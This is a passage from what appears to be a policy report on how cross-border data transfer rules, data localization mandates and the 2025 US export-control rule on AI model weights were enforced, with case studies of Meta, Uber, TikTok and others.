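By 2023 it was customary for exporters to document any transfer with a written assessment, according to a law firm commentary on JD Supra. Exporters keep these assessments in their files until a regulator asks for them, so nobody has counted how many ended with a firm stopping a transfer. The growth of American cloud services in Europe in those years suggests that few did.

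Some firms also moved data to Europe. The law firm Mayer Brown predicted in *Final EDPB Recommendations published on supplementary measures for international personal data transfers* (2021) that the difficulty of following the EDPB's steps might lead organisations to keep more European data in Europe. Microsoft announced its "EU Data Boundary" in May 2021 and finished it in February 2025, allowing European business customers to have their data stored and processed in the region. This reduces transfers, but a European server run by an American company is still arguably within that company's control.

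Many organisations could not map their data transfers, though this sounds like the easiest step. When privacy regulators examined how public bodies use cloud services, the EDPB (2023) reported missing contracts, trouble negotiating terms, and poor knowledge or control of the subcontractors that handled the data. A public body that does not know its provider's subcontractors cannot know which countries its data reaches.

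In 2021 privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising team warned their managers in an internal memo that the company lacked adequate control over how its systems used data, and so could not confidently promise outsiders that it would not use certain data for a certain purpose. They compared user data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake. After the news site Motherboard published the memo in April 2022, Facebook replied that it did not describe the company's extensive controls and that it was wrong to read it as an admission of breaking the law. The memo was mainly about how Facebook's systems used data, not about national borders, but a company that cannot trace data through its own systems will also struggle to say what it has sent abroad, or to bring it back when a regulator orders it to.

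Model weights would be easier to track than the data these laws cover. They exist as one very large file or a modest number of copies, and a developer has strong commercial reasons to know where each copy is.

Outsiders have measured only some parts of compliance, mostly by checking what firms claim in public. Danny Guamán, Jose Del Alamo and Julio Caiza tested 100 Android apps in 2021, comparing the apps' actual foreign transfers with their privacy policies. They found that 66% of the disclosures were ambiguous, inconsistent or missing. The policies often did not tell users clearly where their data went, but the study did not measure how many transfers lacked a legal basis, because a firm can sign the right clauses and still write a bad privacy policy.

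The best audit of self-certification dates from 2008, eight years after Safe Harbor began. Chris Connolly of the Australian consultancy Galexia checked the list of members, which had 1,597 entries. Removing duplicates, lapsed members and defunct firms left 1,109 organisations, and only 348 of them met what he considered the most basic requirements, such as an affordable way for people to complain. He also found 206 organisations that falsely claimed on their websites to be members.

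The FTC had not yet brought a Safe Harbor case when Connolly published. It began in 2009 and eventually brought 39, nearly all of them against firms that falsely claimed to be current members. In January 2014, it announced settlements with twelve companies that had let their certifications lapse. The FTC could easily prove a lapse from the government's own list, but it had to investigate to establish whether a certified firm followed the principles. It rarely alleged that one did not, although it did so against Google, Facebook and Myspace.

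### Meta: 34 months and a fine

The most important case under the clauses concerned Meta, whose transfers had already led to both *Schrems* judgments. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is Meta's lead data protection regulator in the EU because the company has its European headquarters in Dublin. On 28 August 2020, six weeks after *Schrems II*, the DPC sent Meta a preliminary draft decision. Meta went to court, and the Irish High Court stayed the inquiry until 20 May 2021. Meta, Schrems and the US government then made several rounds of written submissions. The DPC sent a draft decision to the other European regulators on 6 July 2022, almost two years after *Schrems II*.

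The EDPB's *Binding Decision 1/2023 on the dispute submitted by the Irish SA* (2023) records that Meta had in the meantime signed the Commission's new clauses, adopted supplementary measures and written a transfer impact assessment. The assessment was in its third version by 31 August 2021, according to the final decision of the Data Protection Commission (2023). Meta concluded that American law and practice already gave the protection that EU law required. The Court of Justice had held the opposite a year earlier, in a case to which Meta was a party.

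Meta's supplementary measures had a similar weakness. Meta argued that the measures only had to "address" or "mitigate" any remaining inadequacies, but the GDPR requires safeguards that compensate for the lack of protection abroad. The DPC found that the measures did not, because Meta's American parent would still have to hand over users' data if it received a PRISM demand. The DPC also rejected Meta's fallback argument that the transfers were covered by the narrow exceptions in Article 49, which cannot justify systematic, bulk transfers of millions of people's data.

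No regulator disputed these findings, but regulators disagreed about the penalty. The DPC wanted only to order Meta to suspend its transfers, because it thought Meta had acted in good faith and a fine would add no meaningful deterrent to the suspension. Four of the 47 other authorities (the Austrian, French, German and Spanish) objected that a suspension governs only future transfers and that Meta should also be fined for past ones. The dispute went to the EDPB, which can impose a solution on the lead regulator.

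Before the ruling, Meta argued that Executive Order 14086, issued in October 2022, had made the facts of the case outdated. The DPC and the EDPB replied that the order could not retroactively change findings made in July 2022. The EDPB also rejected Meta's argument that the practical risk affected an extremely limited number of users. It considered everyone whose account US authorities could have requested to be affected, and Meta reported more than 255 million users in the EU and EEA.

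The EDPB found that Meta must have known its transfers could be unlawful. It could not fully establish that Meta had acted wilfully, because the company had taken some steps to comply, but it found that Meta had acted "at least with the highest degree of negligence". The EDPB told the DPC to start calculating the fine at between 20% and 100% of the legal maximum, according to EDPB's *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook* (2023).

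On 22 May 2023, 34 months after *Schrems II*, the Data Protection Commission (2023) announced that it had fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest fine under the GDPR. It gave the company five months to suspend future transfers and six months to stop unlawfully processing and storing the data already in the United States.

The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide annual turnover, or about $4.7 billion based on Meta's 2022 revenue of about $117 billion. Meta's €1.2 billion fine (then about $1.3 billion) was a little over a quarter of that. The Register's *That Meta GDPR fine is €1.2B* (2023) reports that Meta earned $5.709 billion in the first three months of 2023. At that rate, the fine equaled about three weeks' profit, for 34 months of transfers that Meta had told investors it needed in order to offer Facebook and Instagram in Europe. A company that expected this outcome in July 2020 would have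 had good financial reasons to continue the transfers.

Meta complained, with some justification, that it had been singled out for following the same rules as other American companies doing business in Europe. The DPC's reasoning depended on Section 702, which also covers Google and Microsoft, and thousands of European firms were sending data to those companies under the same contractual clauses.

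The suspension order would have hurt Meta far more than the fine, but it never took effect. McCann FitzGerald's *Key Takeaways from DPC’s Meta Transfers Decision* reproduces the DPC's statement that its orders would stand until the problem was resolved, including by a new adequacy decision. The EU adopted such a decision, for the Data Privacy Framework, seven weeks after the announcement, before Meta had to stop its transfers. The DPC had thought a fine unnecessary because it expected the suspension to be enough, but the fine ended up as the only sanction. Something similar may happen with TikTok. Stanciuc's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* (2026) reports that Ireland's High Court upheld a €530 million fine in June 2026 but told the DPC to reconsider its ban on the company's transfers to China.

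The fine is not final either. In August 2026, more than three years after the fine, Meta was still appealing, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Meta has also asked the EU's General Court to annul the EDPB's decision, in a case that the law firm DAC Beachcroft lists as T-325/23. The General Court had held that companies could not challenge EDPB decisions directly, but the Court of Justice reversed this in February 2026 in a case brought by Meta's subsidiary WhatsApp (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P*, 2026). Meta's own challenge is now more likely to be decided on its merits.

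### Uber: no contract at all

According to Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, Uber's case began when 171 French drivers reported their situation to a French human rights organisation, which complained to the French regulator. The case went to the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. Agence Europe's *Uber fined €290 million for illegally transferring personal data to United States* lists the data Uber had sent to its American parent: account and taxi licence details, location data, photos, payment details, identity documents and, for some drivers, criminal and medical records.

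Uber had no legal tool for these transfers from August 2021 until November 2023. Linklaters' *The Dutch Data Protection Authority has imposed a 290 million fine* explains that Uber had stopped using standard contractual clauses. The European Commission shared the blame. Under its June 2021 decision, the new clauses were for recipients whose handling of the data was not already covered by the GDPR. The GDPR covered Uber's American company directly, and the Commission had no clauses ready for that situation. The Dutch regulator held that a transfer to a company already subject to the GDPR still needs a transfer tool, which is also the position in the EDPB's guidelines.

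In August 2024 the regulator fined Uber €290 million, which Uber called "completely unjustified". The technology industry group CCIA objected to retroactive fines, saying they created legal uncertainty about anything that happened online between 2020 and 2023, from video calls to payments (Euronews, 2024).

Uber's appeal suspends the fine, and SecurityWeek's *Uber to Appeal €290 Million GDPR Fine* reported that the process could take four years. The appeal was still pending two years later, when Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, wrote about a new fine on Uber. The regulator imposed that fine, which is 2.8 times the transfer fine, because software had deactivated drivers' accounts without human review. An unpaid fine can still deter a firm, because the firm has to plan for losing the appeal, but the effect weakens with each year of delay.

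### Google Analytics: the website pays for the provider's law

Regulators also pursued much smaller exporters. In August 2020 noyb filed 101 complaints against websites across Europe that used Google Analytics, which measures website traffic, or Facebook's login tool. Both tools sent visitors' data to the United States. The Google Analytics data included an identifier stored in the visitor's browser, the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and details of the browser.

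The Austrian regulator's decision on one of these complaints became public in January 2022. The website and Google had signed standard clauses, and Google had added measures such as encrypting stored data, reviewing each government demand and publishing figures on them. The regulator found that none of this prevented American intelligence agencies from accessing the data, since Google held the keys. The EDPB's cloud scenario thus applied to a common tool on ordinary websites. The French regulator reached the same result in February 2022 and gave a website one month to comply, if necessary by dropping the tool. The Italian and Danish regulators followed later that year.

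These rulings held the website operator responsible because it was the exporter. The Austrian regulator dismissed the part of the complaint aimed at Google because the transfer rules bind the party that sends the data, not the party that receives it. A health website was therefore held responsible for exposing data to Section 702, which it could not change, while Google was not. The rulings imposed no fines. The first fines in this series came from Sweden in July 2023, when the regulator ordered the telecoms company Tele2 to pay 12 million kronor (about €1 million). A week later, the new framework made transfers to Google lawful again.

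### Bindl: €400 for one visitor

The European Commission also made an unlawful transfer. Thomas Bindl, who lives in Germany, visited the Commission's website for the Conference on the Future of Europe in 2021 and 2022. He registered for an event through the Commission's login page, which offered a "Sign in with Facebook" link. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-354/22* (2025), the link created the conditions for sending his IP address to Meta in the United States. The United States had no adequacy decision at the time, and the Commission had put no other safeguard in place.

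In January 2025 the General Court awarded Bindl €400. According to the law firm Goodwin Procter, this was the first time an EU court had granted compensation for non-material harm from an unlawful international transfer, and the firm thought the judgment might encourage class actions. Bindl lost his complaint about data handled by Amazon's delivery network. The court applied the regulation that governs the EU's own institutions, as Taylor Wessing points out, though that regulation's transfer rules closely follow the GDPR's. It is unclear whether the judgment is final. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit against European Commission for alleged personal data transfers to third countries* marks the case as under appeal, but its timeline lists no appeal.

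The sum is small only because there was one claimant. If each of Facebook's 255 million users in the EEA received €400, Meta would owe €102 billion, 85 times its fine. A court is unlikely to award that much, and each claimant would have to show harm, but such claims could make unlawful transfers far more expensive than regulators' fines have.

### The case for the regime

So far the regime looks weak, with a few large fines, years of delay, and a suspension order that a new adequacy decision overtook. Its defenders can point to changes that do not appear in the list of fines.

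Companies built compliance systems. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), the technology industry's trade association, described internal processes and contract terms as "structured, documented and controllable" safeguards against excessive government demands. It was then lobbying the EDPB for looser rules, so it had reason to make its members look careful. Still, few exporters had studied the surveillance law of the countries they sent data to before *Schrems II*, and afterwards they had to study it, keep a record and show that record to a regulator on request. The EDPB's technical measures also work for backups and research data. A firm that holds its own encryption keys is protected from a foreign order to its host, regardless of how its lawyers assessed that country's law.

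The larger change was in Washington. The US government had little reason to offer the concessions in Executive Order 14086 until its largest companies' data transfers were at risk. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had proposed suspending Facebook's transfers three months before the order. Even if US intelligence agencies collect about as much data as before, the threat to stop transfers led the US government to rewrite its own rules, which no contract between two companies could have done.

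That threat worked because American companies wanted European customers and Washington wanted them to keep those customers. It would be less effective against a government that wanted the data, or a model's weights, more than trade.

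## Requirements to keep data at home: what they achieved

Some governments go further than the EU and order companies to keep certain data inside the country. Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted about 100 of these laws, called localization mandates, in 40 countries in early 2023.

Mandates differ in what they demand, and so in what an inspector can verify.

| Mandate | What the company must do | What an inspector can check |
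|---|---|---|
| Keep a copy at home | Store the data on a domestic server; other copies may go abroad | Whether the domestic copy exists and is up to date |
| Store only at home | Store the data on domestic servers and delete any copy made abroad | Audit reports and deletion records for the company's foreign systems |
| Bar access from abroad | Stop people in other countries from viewing the data | Who has permission to log in, and the records of who did |

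A copy at home is easy to check because the inspector can ask to see it. The other two mandates require the company to show that there is no foreign copy or no foreign reader. An inspector might find a forbidden copy, but can rule one out only by trusting the company's account of its own systems, and many organisations cannot say where their data goes. A copy-at-home rule would also do nothing to keep a model's weights from a foreign recipient, so only the two mandates that are harder to check matter for AI models. The 2025 US rule on bulk personal data is a mandate against foreign readers, as it restricts access from China and several other countries.

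### Russia

Russia's data localization law took effect on 1 September 2015. It required companies that collected personal data from Russian citizens to record and store it in databases inside Russia. Companies could then send copies abroad under the ordinary transfer rules, so in practice the law only made them keep a copy in Russia.

The regulator, Roskomnadzor, punished LinkedIn as a warning to other companies. A Moscow court ruled against LinkedIn in August 2016, a higher court upheld the ruling on 10 November, and internet providers began blocking the site a week later. LinkedIn, which had about 6 million registered users in Russia, told the regulator in March 2017 that it would not move their data there.

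Larger American companies also failed to comply, and for years they paid almost nothing in fines. In April 2019 Moscow courts fined Facebook and Twitter 3,000 roubles each, less than $50, for not telling the regulator where they kept Russians' data. Parliament then raised the maximum to 6 million roubles for a first offence and 18 million for a repeat. Courts fined Facebook 15 million and Twitter 17 million in August 2021, and WhatsApp the full 18 million (about $300,000) in July 2022. These fines were all far below the cost of rebuilding a global service around a Russian database. Russia did block Facebook and Twitter in March 2022, but over the war in Ukraine rather than data storage.

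An amendment in force since 1 July 2025 turned the duty into a prohibition on using foreign databases when collecting Russians' data. Companies can no longer write each record to a Russian and a foreign server at the same time, but they can still send data abroad afterwards if they have notified the regulator. By the time the amendment took effect, several of the companies that had ignored the old wording had left Russia or lost access to its users.

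### India

The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, wrote a stricter rule for a much smaller group of companies. On 6 April 2018 it gave payment companies six months to start storing all their data on Indian payments "only in India", because it wanted unfettered access to the data for supervision. If a payment crossed the border, the company could also keep the foreign part of the record abroad.

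Card networks process payments on global systems, so the bank had to explain what "only" meant. In June 2019 it said that a company could process an Indian payment abroad if it brought the data back to India and deleted it abroad within one business day or 24 hours, whichever came first. Each company also had to submit a board-approved report by a government-approved auditor.

The central bank enforced this by barring companies from signing up new Indian customers, not by fining them. The ban applied to American Express and Diners Club from 1 May 2021 and to Mastercard from 22 July. Existing cards kept working. Mastercard had about a third of the market, and RBL Bank, which issued its credit cards on Mastercard's network, signed an agreement with Visa within days. The central bank lifted each ban because the company had shown satisfactory compliance: Diners Club's in November 2021, Mastercard's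 in June 2022, after eleven months, and American Express's in August 2022, after nearly sixteen.

### Indonesia

In 2012 Indonesia required anyone who ran an electronic system for "public services" to put a data centre and a backup centre in the country within five years. The regulation was unclear about which private companies provided a public service. Many foreign firms did not build the centres, and the government did little to enforce the rule when the deadline passed in October 2017.

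Two years later the government replaced the regulation. Public bodies must still keep their data in Indonesia, unless the technology they need is not available there. Private companies may store and process data abroad if Indonesian authorities can supervise them and get access to the data. Banks and payment firms follow their own regulators' rules. Indonesia no longer controls where most firms keep their data, but it still claims access to it, which was much of the original regulation's purpose.

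### China

China combines storage at home with a permission system for data that leaves. Its *Cybersecurity Law*, in force since June 2017, requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, to store personal information and "important data" in China. Important data is data that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked, altered or misused. The *Data Security Law* of 2021 added a higher category, "core data", which concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, people's livelihoods and major public interests. The law requires stricter management of core data but leaves most of the detail to ministries. The category also appears in Chinese rules on AI models trained on such data.

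From September 2022 many companies needed a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before they could send data abroad. The rule covered companies sending any important data, companies holding personal information on more than a million people, and companies that had sent abroad the personal information of 100,000 people, or the sensitive information of 10,000, since the start of the previous year. Letting someone abroad view data stored in China also counted as sending it abroad. A company had to assess the transfer itself before applying, and an approval lasted two years. The first approval, in January 2023, went to a Beijing hospital for a research project with a medical centre in Amsterdam.

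This rule is the most like an export licence of all the data rules here, and it had two problems that a licence system for other files could share. It covered large numbers of harmless transfers, such as staff records that multinationals sent to headquarters. Companies also could not tell whether their data was "important", because few ministries had published lists.

On 22 March 2024 the regulator loosened the system. It exempted transfers needed for purposes such as hotel bookings, cross-border shopping and staff management, as well as transfers of non-sensitive information on fewer than 100,000 people a year. The threshold for a full assessment rose to a million people a year, or 10,000 for sensitive information. Companies no longer had to treat data as important unless the authorities had told them it was or had published a notice saying so. Approvals now last three years. The regulator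 kept its control over important data. By March 2025 it had completed 298 assessments, 44 of which involved important data, and had rejected seven of those 44.

### TikTok: data stored outside China and read inside it

A company can store data outside a country and still let people there read it. The Irish regulator's case against TikTok was the first enforcement of the European transfer rules to concern remote access, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million* (2025).

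TikTok belongs to ByteDance, a group registered in the Cayman Islands with many of its staff in China. TikTok stored European users' data in Singapore and the United States, and employees in China logged in to maintain and develop the platform. TikTok told the DPC about this access during routine supervision, according to Mulcahy (2025), the High Court judge in the case. The DPC opened an inquiry in September 2021.

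In March 2023 TikTok announced Project Clover, a plan to store European users' data at two data centres in Dublin and one in Norway, according to RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster. Two years later TikTok stored European data by default in a dedicated "enclave" spread over data centres in Europe and the United States, and NCC Group, a British security company, monitored the controls (TikTok, 2025). Staff in China could no longer open restricted data such as email and IP addresses, according to TikTok (2024). They could still see public posts, summary statistics and whatever TikTok needed to run one platform worldwide. TikTok says it replaces identities with codes so that nobody in China can tell who the users are.

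On 30 April 2025 the DPC fined TikTok €530 million and gave it six months to end the access. The fine included €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for a privacy policy that had not named China. No other European regulator objected, whereas four had in Meta's case.

According to the Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2025), TikTok's own lawyers had concluded that Chinese law, including the *National Intelligence Law* and the *Counter-Espionage Law*, fell short of European standards. But TikTok argued that the authorities could lawfully demand only data stored in China, and European data was stored elsewhere. The DPC replied that when an employee in China opens a record, a computer in China processes it, and that TikTok had not shown that such processing fell outside the Chinese laws. In the DPC's view, Project Clover did not solve the problem because the authorities might still obtain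 whatever staff could read in plain text.

The DPC found that TikTok had failed to prove that European data was safe. It did not find that China had taken any of the data, or even that it could. Mulcahy later gave this distinction some weight. No one contested TikTok's evidence that no Chinese authority had ever asked for the data.

Throughout the inquiry, TikTok had maintained that it kept no European data on servers in China. In February 2025 it discovered that it did, and it told the DPC in March according to Mulcahy, or in April according to the regulator. The data was in OnCall, an internal helpdesk hosted in China. Support agents were supposed to summarise each technical fault in a free-text box, but some had pasted in users' personal data, and a small number of these entries concerned Europeans. TikTok moved the data out of China and later reported deleting it.

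The amount was small, and nobody has suggested that TikTok put it there on purpose. But the mistake shows that someone with permission to read a record can copy it into any other system they use, and a gateway around the main database will not detect the copy. In July 2025 the DPC opened a second inquiry into the storage, which included an on-site inspection, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026).

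### The litigation since

TikTok appealed in May 2025. Under Irish law an appeal automatically suspends a fine but not an order to stop transfers, so TikTok asked the High Court to suspend the order too. It estimated that cutting off its staff in China would cost $1.7 billion in lost profit in Europe over three years and $3.1 billion in extra personnel costs elsewhere in the group. It also expected thousands of employees to move out of China and normal operations to resume only in 2029. The accounting firm Grant Thornton prepared these estimates for TikTok from ByteDance's figures, and the DPC's expert disputed the method. If they are roughly right, the order would have cost about eight times as much as the fine.

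Mulcahy granted the suspension in November 2025. He accepted that TikTok could probably never recover such losses from the state if it won. He weighed this against the rights of 159 million monthly users, many of them young, and concluded that the risk to them during a short delay did not appear significant. The DPC had taken more than three years over the inquiry and had not used its emergency powers. The Supreme Court left the suspension in place on 30 April 2026, RTÉ reported. It also set a stricter test for later cases, with a strong initial presumption that a regulator's decision should take effect, according to Matheson's *Raising the bar*.

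The High Court ruled on the appeal itself in June 2026 and rejected most of it. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok decision* (2026) explains that a regulator can examine the exporter's assessment instead of doing its own study of foreign law, and that a gap in the assessment is enough to make the transfer unlawful. This helps regulators, who would otherwise have to prove how Chinese intelligence law works in practice.

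But Mulcahy also found that the DPC had made two errors. It had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law, which TikTok sent in March 2025 to fill the gap the DPC had identified in its draft decision. It had also dismissed Project Clover's privacy measures without giving reasons. He therefore cancelled the order to stop the transfers and told the DPC to reconsider. The News International's *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (2026) reports that the regulator plans to decide "in the coming period". Stanciuc notes that staff in China can keep their access until then.

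The size of the fine is also less settled than early press reports suggested. The June ruling upheld the DPC's power to fine TikTok, but McCann FitzGerald reports that the judge left the amount for a further judgment. In July, Newman's *TikTok to see more clarity on GDPR fine calculation from EU court* (2026) reported that the EU's Court of Justice was due to give guidance that the Irish court would use. TikTok has not paid, and the DPC has collected barely €20 million of the roughly €4.5 billion in fines it has imposed on all companies, because a court must confirm each fine before it falls due, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

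### What localization did for security, policing, industry and privacy

Governments have good reason to keep some data at home, and Russia's card payments are the best example. In March 2014, Visa and Mastercard cut off several Russian banks because of American sanctions. Russia responded by building its own processing system and requiring domestic card payments to go through it. When both networks left the country in March 2022, cards issued in Russia kept working there. A government that fears sanctions or a foreign supplier's sudden departure can reasonably want this independence. But Russia gained it by processing payments at home, and storing copies of the payment records there would not have kept the cards working.

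Ukraine learned that keeping data at home can put it at risk. Its law kept government data off foreign cloud services until parliament changed it shortly before the invasion of February 2022. Ministries then copied their records to data centres abroad. Microsoft reported that an early Russian missile strike hit a government data centre, though it hosted some of the records and so had an interest in telling the story.

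In a study first circulated in 2022, Peter Swire and DeBrae Kennedy-Mayo of Georgia Tech assessed how strict localization would affect cybersecurity, using ISO 27002, a widely used international list of security practices. They judged that it would interfere with 13 of the list's 14 groups of controls, for instance because a company could not pool attack data from several countries or let foreign specialists test its systems. This was a legal and technical analysis, and nobody seems to have compared actual break-ins before and after a localization mandate.

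Police access is the aim officials mention most often. An Indian detective who wants emails from an American provider normally has to go through the US Justice Department, and a panel appointed by President Barack Obama found in 2013 that such requests took about ten months on average. Moving the emails to Mumbai would not necessarily help, because American law generally forbids American providers to give the content of messages to foreign governments, and lawyers usually read the prohibition as applying wherever the server is. In 2018 the United States created an exception for countries that sign agreements letting their police request data directly from the company. The first agreement, with the United Kingdom, took effect in October 2022 and did not require anyone to move a server. India's central bank did get the access it wanted, but it was asking companies that it licensed.

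The economic studies nearly all find losses, and advocates of open trade wrote most of them. In 2014 Matthias Bauer and colleagues at ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, fed estimates of the cost of data rules into a standard model of the world economy. They estimated that the laws each country had passed or proposed would cut GDP by 0.1% in India, 0.5% in Indonesia and 1.1% in China. The model assumed that the rules raise costs, so it could hardly have shown a gain. The laws also included privacy duties, so the estimates cover more than localization. In a 2021 statistical study for ITIF, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, Nigel Cory and Luke Dascoli estimated that a one-point rise on their scale of data restrictions cuts a country's trade output by 7% and its productivity by 2.9% over five years.

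Better evidence comes from a 2020 academic study by Martina Ferracane, Janez Kren and Erik van der Marel of firms and industries, mostly in developed countries, from 2006 to 2016. Where data rules tightened, productivity suffered in the industries that rely most on data. Van der Marel had also worked on the ECIPE study, and its index again mixes localization with other rules, so the result is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

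It is less clear whether mandates build a local industry. Alibaba opened a cloud data centre in Jakarta in 2018, while Indonesia's old rule was in force. Google opened one in 2020 and Amazon in 2021, after the government had dropped the rule for most private companies. Demand from Indonesia's large population probably explains these openings more than the law does.

How well localization protects privacy depends on the government at home. In 2018 Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to a state-owned company's data centre in Guizhou province, and moved the keys that unlock the data to China as well. Apple says it controls the keys, but Chinese authorities no longer have to ask anyone in the United States for the data. Local storage does not stop ordinary leaks either. In March 2022 an interactive map online showed the names, addresses and phone numbers of customers of a food delivery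 service run by Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. A court fined the company 60,000 roubles, less than $1,000.

### Where companies complied

India's rule worked best, and the central bank had several advantages in enforcing it. It supervised a limited number of known payment companies, none of which could operate without its authorisation, and the Indian market was too large for them to abandon. A ban on new customers cost the companies money at once, and more every month, so they gained nothing by prolonging the dispute, whereas delay has mostly benefited companies fined in Ireland.

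Russia's regulator faced many foreign websites and could not punish them by withdrawing a licence. Blocking was its one strong sanction, and it was probably easier to use on LinkedIn than on a service that most Russians opened every day. Indonesia also had a large market, but its rule covered a large, undefined group of companies, and the government never penalised one to deter the others.

China's large market and its control over licences give the government leverage over foreign companies. Foreign companies can generally offer cloud services there only through a Chinese partner that holds the licence, which is how Apple's data came to be stored in Guizhou. Tesla, which makes cars in Shanghai, announced in 2021 that it had set up a data centre in China for the data its cars collect there.

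The European market was enough to get TikTok to build data centres in Dublin and Norway without a localization law. TikTok puts the cost of the programme, Project Clover, at €12 billion over ten years, more than twenty times the fine. But it was not willing to run the platform without its engineers in China.

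## American export licences for model weights, 2025 and 2026

The United States has twice tried to control AI models through export licences rather than localization mandates. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's export control office (BIS) issued a rule covering the weights of the most advanced models, then dropped it two days before companies had to comply. In June 2026 the department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its models, although customers had only hosted access. It lifted the order after 18 days.

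### Which models the 2025 rule covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule added entry 4E091 to the government's list of controlled items. The entry covered the weights of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, meaning single calculations such as one multiplication or addition.

BIS used training computation as a proxy for capability because, for a given architecture, more computation generally produces a better model. It did not control models below its computation threshold because copies of them were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered their own. The government's experts expected models above the threshold to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

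Developers had to count fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model, as well as the main training run. They could leave out data collection and selection. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data from a single closed model, the developer also had to count the operations spent on generating that data and on training the model that produced it. Without this rule, a developer could have used a very large closed model to train a smaller one that stayed under the threshold.

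Open weights were exempt. BIS judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being, since small research groups use them to study safety and small firms build products on them. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The exemption also covered private models adapted from open-weight ones, as long as the extra training stayed within a limit of at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

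BIS also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, because anyone planning harm could simply download the open one. To apply this test, an exporter needed to know how many operations it would take, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best open-weight model on common benchmarks. Calling that number E and the model's own training operations C, the exporter needed a licence or an exception if the weights were closed and:

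C ≥ 10²⁶ and C ≥ E

E could rise when someone published a stronger model, but better training methods could not lower it. BIS did not limit the test to American open-weight models, so a Chinese company could have freed some closed American models from the rule by publishing a strong model of its own.

Take the earlier illustration of a model with 2 trillion parameters, and suppose that it uses all of them on each of 8 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text. In a worked example for a very simple model, BIS counted two operations per parameter to process a piece of data and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Six operations per parameter per token gives:

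Main training run: 6 × (2 × 10¹²) × (8 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²⁵
Fine-tuning (assumed): 1.0 × 10²⁵
Total: 1.06 × 10²⁶

The main training run alone falls just short of the threshold, but fine-tuning takes the model over it. Suppose the developer keeps the weights closed, and matching the best open-weight model would take 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Entry 4E091 then covers the model. If a competitor later published the weights of a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to match, the developer could export its own weights freely.

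### Who could receive the weights

The licence requirement applied to every country, and for most recipients BIS would have reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason to approve. BIS explained that a single leak could give a terrorist group the model's full abilities permanently, and that further copies would be hard to stop.

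A licence exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or 18 other places. Ten were EU members (France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland), and the others were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The list left out the other 17 EU members, including Poland, Austria and Portugal. BIS chose places whose governments had taken measures against diversion and where firms were likely to use AI in ways that served American and allied interests. An EU adequacy decision, by contrast, depends on how well a country protects individuals.

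The company's headquarters mattered more than the location of its servers. The results below are for the model in the example and assume that each data centre meets the rule's security conditions.

| Who wants to use the model | What the rule required |
|---|---|
| German carmaker, storing the weights in Germany | No licence |
| German carmaker, storing the weights in Brazil | No licence |
| German carmaker, storing the weights in China | Licence, because the exception did not extend to China |
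| Brazilian bank, storing the weights in Brazil | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Brazilian bank's subsidiary, storing the weights in Germany | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Brazilian bank, using the model through a programming interface | No licence |

The last row reflects BIS's decision to control where companies stored the weights without adding new restrictions on hosted access. BIS wanted foreign users to keep the benefits of the best models.

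Under the security conditions, a data centre that held the weights had to meet the standard that the US government sets for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. The operator needed round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time, and had to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used. It also had to vet staff and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, army or intelligence services of China or another country under a US arms embargo.

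To guard against slow theft, one condition required the operator to work out how fast each interface needed to send data for legitimate use and cap it at that rate. If someone could extract the weights within six months at that rate, the interface could offer only narrow functions, such as answering queries. For the 2-terabyte file in the example, six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so this restriction applied to any interface that could send at least about 1 megabit per second, which is slower than many home internet connections.

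European exporters assess their own transfers. The American rule would have provided a much stronger safeguard by requiring an outside assessor to check the recipient's building and systems every year. But BIS postponed these conditions until January 2026, so nobody learned how many foreign data centres could meet them.

BIS also relaxed the deemed-export rule for the weights by waiving the licence for permanent, regular employees of companies based in the United States or a favoured place. An American laboratory could therefore have let its Indian and Chinese researchers keep working on its best models.

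### Models trained abroad

A rule limited to American models would have pushed foreign customers towards foreign models. BIS therefore extended its jurisdiction through the "foreign direct product" rule, which lets it control some goods made abroad with American technology. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes thousands of advanced chips, and BIS found that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology. It treated the data centre as the "plant" that produced the weights, and those chips as a major component of that plant.

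A French developer that trained such a model in France on controlled chips would have fallen under American law. It could have used the exception to send the weights to a German company, but would have needed an American licence to send them to a Brazilian one. Later fine-tuning or compressing the model on other chips would not have changed this.

BIS also warned American cloud companies about training models for the US subsidiaries of foreign firms. If an Indian firm's subsidiary, for example, rented American servers to train a model above the threshold, the cloud company had to ask whether the customer planned to send the weights abroad. A company that ignored the warning risked liability for helping with an illegal export.

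### A withdrawal without a repeal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and that it would not enforce it in the meantime.

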